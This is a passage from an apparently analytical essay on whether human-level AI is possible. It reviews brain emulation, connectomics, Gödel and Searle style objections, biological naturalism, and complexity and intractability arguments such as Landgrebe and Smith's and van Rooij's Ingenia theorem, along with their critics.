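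Emulating a brain requires much less than the full thesis. Neurons are warm, and their voltages jitter constantly as the channels in their membranes open and close at random. Any detail much smaller than this jitter can't reliably carry a signal, so a simulation with limited precision and a source of random numbers should be enough. The simulation would not reproduce a particular person's thoughts one by one, because small differences grow, but two perfect copies of that person would diverge too. Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this reasoning because they think no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the brain.

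Even if computers can simulate a brain in principle, the computation required depends enormously on the level of detail. A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, and simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At just one operation per atom per step, simulating one second of brain activity would take about 10^41 operations, or about two trillion years on Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

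Simulating a brain's neurons takes far less computation than simulating its atoms. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a realistic electrical model of a neuron takes 1.2 million operations per second, so the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10^17. The LineShine supercomputer performs about twenty times as many. The weak form of the thesis therefore does little to show that emulation is feasible. Emulation is feasible only if most of what the atoms in a brain do is irrelevant to how the brain behaves.

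### How far brain emulation has got

Neuroscientists are trying to find out which details matter by working with small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the field and distinguishes simulation from emulation, which is essential for judging the field's results. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to match them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent one.

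By this standard, an AI can resemble a person without emulating one. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

An emulation needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the AI's tracing errors. The table shows neuron counts, taken from the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and how far mapping and modelling have progressed.

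| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, from several individuals | crawling in a zigzag, simple responses to the senses |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | turning to follow a moving background, control of eye position |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | feeding and grooming responses |
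| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a millionth of the brain | no behaviour |

Most recently, in September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord carries signals between the brain and the body, so researchers can now trace a path from the eyes to the muscles. Januszewski and Jain describe the map as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, but they say that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

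Philip Shiu and colleagues had already used an earlier map to build a simple model of the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which they tuned by hand (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The model still recovered parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. In these cases, the wiring explains much of what the circuits do, and a computer can reproduce that wiring without the living cells.

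In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated body and released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The simulated brain has much less control than it appears to in the video. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, but the model uses only a handful of them. Separate controllers, which the team trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The model also largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

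Another experiment shows how little the walking proves. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to a roundworm's connectome. They randomly connected signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well as the "brain", because all the learning took place in the artificial network they had added.

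Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is not a full copy. The same caution applies to the videos hobbyists made from the male fly's connectome in September, which showed virtual flies playing computer games. The maker of a video featuring the rhythm game Beat Saber said the virtual fly had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others.

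The roundworm is the most discouraging case, because nobody has emulated the whole animal in the forty years since scientists published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) attributes this partly to data sets that are too small and come from different worms. A wiring map also leaves out much of what neurons do. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the map did not predict, because neurons also influence each other with chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

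So far, brain emulation supports Chalmers's argument only weakly. Researchers have reproduced fragments of the behaviour of very small animals, and his "before long" allows centuries for the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main shortage is of data. They estimate that a single advanced chip could provide enough computing power to run simple neuron models of a whole mouse brain, though it has too little memory. But they also say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Researchers haven't found a brain process that computers can't simulate, but they haven't yet shown that they can leave out most of the chemistry.

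### Gödel, Penrose and mathematical insight

Some philosophers and scientists think that emulation on a computer must fail, because human thought includes something that no algorithm can do. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas based such an argument on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed how to construct, for any set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false. So if the rules are consistent, the statement is true and the rules can't prove it. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true and therefore can't be a machine following those rules.

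The argument's weak point is that a person can see only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and a machine following the rules can prove that too. To get further than the machine, the person would have to know that the rules are consistent. This would be hard to know for rules long enough to describe a human brain, and people often hold inconsistent beliefs.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further and suggested that the brain exploits quantum processes that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. Computers can simulate known quantum mechanics, however slowly, so his proposal relies on a future theory of physics. Most physicists also doubt that delicate quantum states could last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect thought.

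Chalmers replies that even if brains use a special quantum process, as Penrose proposes, they are still physical systems, and engineers could try to build artificial systems that use it too. Penrose's view is therefore an objection to intelligence on ordinary computers, but not to artificial intelligence in general. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, and Chalmers similarly replies that an artificial system needn't follow such rules either.

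Even that narrower objection is weaker now, because mathematical insight was the main example of something no algorithm could provide, and ordinary digital computers now do original mathematics. In December 2026, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming called the previous few weeks' advances "staggering". Penrose could still be right about how human mathematicians think, but AI evidently doesn't need to think the same way to do much of their work.

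### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might behave just like a person but denied that this would mean it understood anything. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes answers that make sense to a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

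Ned Block imagined an even simpler method, in which a machine looks up everything it says. Its builders have stored sensible replies for every conversation that could take place within an hour. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies.

Critics of Searle usually answer that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Nobody could build Block's machine, though. There are about 10^1431 possible strings of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so its list would not fit in the universe. A real machine that talked equally well would have to work out most of its replies, which makes it much less obvious that such a machine would lack intelligence.

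Neither thought experiment challenges the claim that a machine could perform as well as a person, since that is the starting assumption of both. Chalmers sets them aside for this reason, and observes that systems with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they truly understood anything. He also holds that a system that copied the brain's internal computational structure, not just its outputs, would understand and be conscious, but the argument about capability doesn't depend on this.

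People mostly want answers, plans and decisions from intelligence, and these are the same whether they come from a brain or a simulation of one. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and a simulated chess player wins real games. Searle's other well-known comparison, that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm, holds because wetness requires water, whereas answers, plans and decisions don't require a particular material.

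### Swampman

A different objection is that thought requires the right history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks out, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise these friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words, because it never learned them.

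Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion from a theory of what makes a brain state represent something. On his view, a state represents the presence of food, for example, because evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating food. A state that arose by chance has no such function, even if it makes the body reach for an apple.

Swampman is made of the same kind of material as Davidson, so the example has no bearing on silicon as a material. It concerns a different feature that every known human-level intelligence shares, a history of evolving and growing up. Davidson's description implies that this history is unnecessary for capability, since Swampman can do everything that Davidson could. Even if Davidson is right that Swampman's essays have no meaning for Swampman, Swampman could still write essays good enough for a journal to publish.

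AI systems also differ from Swampman because their structure has a history. An emulation would copy its structure from a brain that had learned its words in the usual way. A trained neural network has its own history, in which training strengthened some internal states because they helped it give correct answers. Dretske's theory might well count this as learning. In practice, history matters mainly because structures as complicated as a brain don't arise by chance, so engineers need a process that produces them.

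### When chemistry does the work

The most serious objection for engineers is that intelligence may depend on the fine chemistry of living cells. The roundworm provides some support for this. Its 300 neurons use more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can change how other neurons behave for seconds or hours. A model that contains only wires and electrical pulses omits these effects and could fail as a result.

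But even if a brain uses some chemical, intelligence in general may not need it. Saad similarly argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that learning that human consciousness resides in the brain and not the heart has no direct bearing on whether an AI could be conscious. Likewise, a neuropeptide might be indispensable in a worm, for example by keeping it searching after its food runs out, but a computer might do the same job with a single stored number.

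Chemistry might matter because it changes which signals neurons send. In that case engineers can include its effects in a simulation, though this takes more computation, or find another mechanism that has the same effects. If chemistry matters in some way that doesn't change any signal, it can't affect what a brain does, because a brain controls the body only through the signals and chemicals it sends out. Chemistry would be an obstacle to capability only if it affected behaviour and could not be simulated or replaced, and nobody has identified a process like that.

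Brains need metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells alive, but intelligence itself may not. A neuron that stops using energy dies and can no longer signal. A transistor also needs power, but it doesn't have to rebuild itself continually from food.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Much of the current debate about living matter concerns consciousness, which is different from intelligence. Philosophers usually call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, while intelligence concerns what a system can do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view called biological naturalism.

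In 2026 Seth, Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argued more briefly in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should treat this as the default position. They gave three reasons. First, intelligence and consciousness are different, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. Second, computation may not be enough for consciousness, because they claim that what a brain does is inseparable from what it is made of. Third, several theories tie consciousness to particular physical features, such as metabolism or electromagnetic fields.

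The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell replied in November. In *Could AI become conscious?* (Mitchell, 2026), he agrees that current AI systems are probably not conscious and that intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness, but he notes that this distinction doesn't show what future systems could be. He finds no real evidence in the article that a brain's functions are inseparable from its material, and no explanation of why metabolism or electromagnetic fields should matter.

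Mitchell also rejects the idea that brains string together simple logical operations as digital computers do. He proposes a middle position, in which mental capacities depend on functions that need not be computations in that narrow sense. For example, neuroscientists can describe how a brain accumulates evidence and makes a decision once the evidence reaches a threshold. The biological details differ between species and even between regions of one brain, but the description stays the same.

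Only the claim about inseparability implies a limit on AI's capabilities. If no other material could do what neurons do, silicon would fall short in intelligence as well as in consciousness. Mitchell's examples are evidence against this, because researchers can already separate those functions from the details of particular neurons and simulate them on digital computers. The distinction between intelligence and consciousness, by contrast, allows for AI that is extremely intelligent but not conscious at all. Metabolism and fields would matter for capability only if they changed behaviour in ways that engineers couldn't reproduce.

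In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) argues that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it includes performing any function, so whatever an AI system does counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. He thinks it is arbitrary to suspect that only consciousness depends on overlooked biology, since planning towards a goal or imagining a situation might depend on it too. He regards this as an empirical question, and adds that even if researchers found such a dependence, computers might one day replicate the biology responsible.

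*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify the disagreement by describing a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism in its environment. Theories of consciousness differ over which level is critical. Human-level AI only has to match humans at the level of behaviour. Someone can therefore believe that consciousness depends on being a living organism and still expect silicon to match people at every cognitive task.

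### Building with neurons

Even if the sceptics are also right about capability, and it requires neurons, engineers could build with neurons. Searle himself thought an artificial system could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and the surest way to get those powers is to use the same cells.

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, took a small step in this direction. Brett Kagan and colleagues grew layers of roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). They connected the cells to a version of Pong, the early video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Electrical pulses at different places on the chip indicated where the ball was, and the activity of neurons in certain regions moved the paddle.

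Hitting the ball had no inherent benefit for the neurons, so the researchers needed some form of feedback. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular pulse. When it missed, they received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The researchers chose these signals on the theory that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable. Rallies began to get longer within five minutes, but not in control cultures that received no feedback. The cultures still played poorly. Other scientists objected strongly to the word "sentience" in the paper's title, but the evidence of learning doesn't depend on that word.

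This experiment is very far from producing general intelligence, but it shows that people can assemble neurons into an arrangement that never evolved and get it to improve at a task no animal faced in nature. The brain is an existence proof for systems like this without any assumption about materials, because both are made of neurons. The remaining doubt is whether engineers could grow, connect, feed and train billions of these cells.

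Even if substrate independence is false, artificial intelligence would still be possible using living neurons. That would not show that intelligence can run on chips, which is what most AI companies are trying to build. B. V. Bowden's complaint that having children is an easier way to make human brains would also apply. Cultured neurons need a constant supply of nutrients and eventually die. Nobody knows how to copy what one dish of cells has learned into another, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy a trained neural network in minutes.

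## Arguments that a physical brain still cannot be modelled or learned

Some critics accept that the brain is an ordinary physical object but still think that people will never build its equal. They argue that a program needs an adequate description of intelligence, and that people can neither work out this description nor get a computer to learn it from examples. If they are right, human-level AI is not feasible, even though the brain shows that intelligence is physically possible.

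### No model of a complex system

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made this case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they answer their critics and describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, however fast computers become. A computer can only run algorithms, and on their account algorithms implement mathematical models. So a computer can reproduce what a system does only if somebody can obtain an adequate model of it.

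Landgrebe and Smith think this is possible for what they call logic systems, whose behaviour follows explicit equations, but not for complex systems. The parts of a complex system affect one another, energy keeps flowing through it, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings and can take new forms. As a result, even the range of states it might enter doesn't stay fixed. They accept that partial models of complex systems, including language models, can work, but they deny that anyone can model everything a brain does.

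Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's argument step by step. In outline, it runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
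5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that "nobody can" could mean either that mathematicians don't currently know how to model complex systems fully or that doing so is impossible. The book claims the latter. It compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

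But the book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith review the known methods and say that a solution would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that no such discovery will come. The doubts of great physicists are evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't show that it is impossible. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

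### A gamble with two averages

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity, a concept from statistics and physics, to explain why complex systems resist modelling. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate cases. For example, one person who rolls a die six thousand times and six thousand people who each roll it once will almost certainly get averages close to 3.5. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, so data about a whole population can be a poor guide to what will happen to one member of it.

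Their example is a repeated gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over many players in one round is:

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

The average wealth of a very large group therefore grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many losses as wins, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That player's growth per round is:

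√0.9 ≈ 0.949

This is a loss of about 5% a round. If players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left. About six players in seven lose money, and a few very large winnings account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. The usual theoretical guarantee that a trained model will do about as well on future cases as on past ones holds only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in the future as it was in the past. But people keep producing situations that no earlier sample contained, for example by changing their intentions in the middle of a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can collect an adequate sample of human behaviour.

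A popular argument for neural networks relies on the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith also object, correctly, that this theorem leaves open whether training will ever find the right network and whether a network could approximate a function that doesn't stay fixed.

But non-ergodicity is not what makes a system hard to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic were enough to model it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which implies that the difficulty with those systems comes from something else. An even simpler example is a coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, then tossed for ever. This process is non-ergodic because each run is all heads or all tails, while the average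 over many runs is half heads. Yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the others in that run.

The changing distribution is a more serious problem, but a learner can succeed without a guarantee of success. A child who has practised addition only with numbers below a thousand can learn to add larger ones, because the rule stays the same. How well a learner handles new cases depends on whether what it has learned still holds when circumstances change.

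People face the same problem, since they also learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. They therefore accept that at least one kind of physical system can do it, but they still need to show that no program can.

### Predicting a brain and matching its abilities

People who expect brain emulation to succeed often appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith consider the thesis an unsupported conjecture, but they also argue that it would not be enough even if it were true. They grant that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour given the equations and the starting conditions. For a brain, they say, this would mean knowing the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting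 particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

Nobody has any prospect of measuring the state of all 10^26 particles in a brain, but intelligence can't depend on so much detail. Two people who can both do long division have brains that differ in the position of almost every particle. Human embryos routinely grow into intelligent people, yet their genomes have only about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory and can't specify the state of so many particles.

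Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not forecast what happens in an open environment. No person can forecast that either, so a machine could deal with its surroundings as well as a person does without predicting them any better.

In their book they also warn that an approximate model's results will deviate exponentially from reality. This happens in weather models, where small errors in the starting data grow until, after about two weeks, the forecast is of little use for any particular day. But the simulated weather still contains realistic storms and fronts. In the same way, a simulated person might still talk and reason sensibly after diverging from the original. Errors in the simulation could also destroy its intelligence, so the comparison shows only that diverging from the original doesn't necessarily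 do so.

The philosopher Simon (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. He grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems cannot be modelled adequately, but distinguishes emulating the general kind of thing that brains do from emulating one particular brain. A computer might manage the first without an adequate model of any one brain, and failing at the second would not show that brains aren't computers. He calls this the Argument from Synthetic Music. A synthesiser can play a convincing violin part without matching any violinist's performance exactly.

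Rapaport points out that there is no generic brain to copy. Human abilities cover a wide range, and an AI only has to fall within it. He also questions the standard of accuracy that Landgrebe and Smith demand. They write that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, which is impossible where complex systems are involved. But human drivers don't have that reliability either, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith also expect a machine with an inadequate model of language to miss puns and to answer a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both.

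Rapaport goes further and argues that acting at all may require incomplete models. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that anyone who tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed by the world's complexity to act. A hot-air balloonist, for example, needs to know the temperature of the air in the balloon but not the position of each molecule.

### Coping without a model

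Landgrebe and Smith also use human success as evidence that brains are not computers. Simon reconstructs the argument as follows. The world is full of complex systems that no computation can model adequately, yet people cope with them. So brains are not computers, because a computer could cope only by modelling some of these systems adequately.

Simon replies that this depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with reliable models of these systems would, people don't cope, because they fail to foresee financial crashes, wars and the behaviour of their own relatives. If it means something less demanding, like usually finding food and avoiding accidents, a computer might cope too, because rough calculations are often useful.

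Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people cope with the world through dynamical coupling, in which a creature and its surroundings continually influence each other. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's standard example of this is the governor that James Watt used to control steam engines. The governor keeps an engine's speed steady without calculating anything. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down.

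This example supports the idea that intelligent behaviour may not always require a model, but a governor is also a machine. Engineers used governors for decades before the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical theory of them in 1868. If much of intelligence works this way, engineers might be able to build it before they can describe it. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a computer could reproduce the couplings that people rely on, but that would limit software, not everything engineers can make.

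Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the claim that producing intelligence requires a model of it, because natural selection produced brains without a description of one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution produced organisms, whereas a computer needs an algorithm. But engineers can use a training procedure to find the algorithm, as developers of neural networks do. This leaves the question of whether such a procedure could find human-level intelligence in a realistic amount of time.

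### The problem of learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning to produce human-like behaviour from data is intractable. This means that it is possible in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for it to be practical.

Computer scientists usually consider a method manageable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million steps. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 steps. The supercomputer LineShine would take about 18,000 years to carry them out. At size 500, the second method would need about 10^150 steps, and no computer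 that anyone could build would ever finish.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The only limit on the program is that its length must not exceed K, which represents the available computer memory.

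A string of n bits describes each situation s, and another string of bits describes each behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that count as human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation in a human-like way. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random response is human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the first probability must exceed the second.

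This margin can be tiny. Suppose a situation takes n = 1,000 bits to describe and has two possible responses, one of them human-like. A random guess is right half the time. The margin could be 1/n², or one in a million, so a program that was right 50.0001% of the time would be good enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

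Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia theorem is the claim that it is intractable even with such a low standard.

### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. (Like most results of this kind, this relies on the standard but unproven assumption that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution.)

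In Perfect-vs-Chance, a computer receives random strings of bits, each with an answer of 0 or 1. It has to decide between two cases, one of which is guaranteed to hold. Either some short, fast program gives the right answer every time, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.

These possibilities are very different, but they are hard to tell apart because there are so many short programs. For example, there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits. Even if it is quick to check whether a given string is a program that gives the right answers, finding such a program among them can take far too long.

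Suppose that Ingenia did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings of bits as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to produce a program.
3. Test this program on new examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program does clearly better than guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

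The whole procedure would be fast and very probably give the right answer. But Hirahara's result implies that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that may seem human-like but will behave differently from people in an exponentially large number of situations. They also reject the idea of building human-level abilities one at a time, because if engineers could easily produce and combine all the parts, they could easily produce the whole, which the theorem rules out.

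Van Rooij and colleagues don't dispute that the brain is an existence proof. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour, and they accept that this algorithm may run quickly. They argue that the algorithm is hard to find. Similarly, a long password works instantly for its owner, but that doesn't help anyone else guess it. To make this point, they cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

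The obvious objection is that evolution did find the algorithm. Some psychologists explain how people can think quickly by saying that evolution gave them efficient mental tools. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a 2020 article by Rich, van Rooij and two other researchers, argued that this does not remove the difficulty, because finding the right set of tools can itself be intractable. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that evolution finds solutions easily. But evolution did produce human minds, so people who make this reply still have to explain how.

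### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof addresses a different problem from the one it is meant to address. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples that come from human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not involve people, so a method could be very good at learning human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction.

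Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of words that break every rule of grammar. A learner whose assumptions fit these regularities can succeed despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would imply that classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. Every step of the proof would stay the same if "classify the photographs in ImageNet" replaced "behave like a person".

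Guerzhoy's other example is the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A computer can easily learn to do this however large the image is, yet the proof would apply to it just as well. A defender of the theorem could object that one collection of photographs doesn't show how the difficulty grows as the task gets bigger, but that objection doesn't apply to this example.

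The underlying mistake is to treat the hardest cases of a problem as typical. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in general. But if the cities all lie on a circle, the shortest route is to visit them in order around it. Rapaport likewise replies to Landgrebe and Smith that people can solve some versions of this problem. To show that human-like AI is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

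Guerzhoy considers an argument based on encryption. People can follow encryption methods designed to be impossible to work out from examples. A record of human behaviour could therefore contain messages and their encrypted versions, and no fast learner could discover the rule that connects them. But another person who saw only those examples couldn't discover it either. People learn to encrypt messages because somebody explains the method, and a machine's training data could also include the explanation. So the fact that some human behaviour can't be learned from examples doesn't show that people have an ability machines must lack.

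Guerzhoy argues that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, but he does not claim to have shown that it is. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and he allows that engineers may never find the right starting assumptions for a learner.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has publicly suggested that it matters that the theorem covers only sources a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction excludes some extreme cases, but it doesn't repair the proof, because plenty of sources that a computer can sample efficiently look nothing like human behaviour, such as one that produces meaningless strings of letters.

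Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the theorem as established and do not discuss this objection. They write that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI, but allow that AI systems may match people on well-defined tasks. An early version of the article stated that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. The version published in June 2026 changed this to "cannot realistically" and applied it only to reliability across many domains. This more cautious claim still needs a proof that human behaviour is a hard case.

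Van Rooij and Guest mainly worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for explanations of the mind. They point out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain what caused them. This example is a good reason to distinguish prediction from explanation, and it also counts against Landgrebe and Smith, because sailors could rely on the tables without a model of what caused the tides.

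### What brains and evolution rule out

Evolution's resources were enormous but limited. Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate is that replaying evolution in a computer would take about 3 × 10^51 operations. If the number of operations a search needs doubles with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, it passes that estimate at about 170 bits, the length of a 21-character text message. People deal with situations that take far more than 170 bits to describe, so evolution can't have found human intelligence through a search that needs so many operations. Either evolution was extraordinarily lucky, which our existence can't rule out, or human-level intelligence is much easier to find than the hardest cases of AI-by-Learning.

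Evolution is not strictly a counterexample to the Ingenia theorem, because it had no examples of human behaviour to imitate. Many other kinds of intelligent animal might have evolved instead, and natural selection would have been equally successful. But engineers don't have to imitate people either. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as one target, but a machine that matched people's abilities while behaving quite differently would still be human-level AI. Even a sound proof about imitation would not rule out such a machine.

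Children come closer to solving Ingenia's problem, since they learn to talk and act like the people around them from a few years of examples. If brains are computers, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, a child's brain must contain a practical procedure for learning human behaviour. Children rely on assumptions that evolution built into their brains, but they show that a system with suitable assumptions can learn human behaviour in a few years.

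The existence of brains refutes any argument against AI that would apply to every physical process. That would include Landgrebe and Smith's argument if it implied that nothing physical could deal with a changing, non-ergodic world. But brains don't refute the claim that a particular method will fail, just as the existence of birds didn't mean that people could fly by jumping from towers with wings strapped to their arms.

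An argument against one method of building an intelligent machine has little force against other methods. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who assumes that the only way to reach the Moon is with a ladder, and then proves that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith are almost certainly right that nobody will build an intelligent machine by measuring every particle in a brain. To show that no machine will ever match people, they would have to rule out every other method, including those nobody has thought of.

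People can test claims about a particular method by trying it. Landgrebe and Smith predict that language models will be unable to handle token sequences (the fragments of text they process) that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. Most long sentences that people type have never appeared anywhere before, and language models routinely answer them. AI systems have also produced original mathematics, which they can't have copied from their training data. Learning from examples may still have some other limit below the human level.

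## The role of the body, upbringing and society

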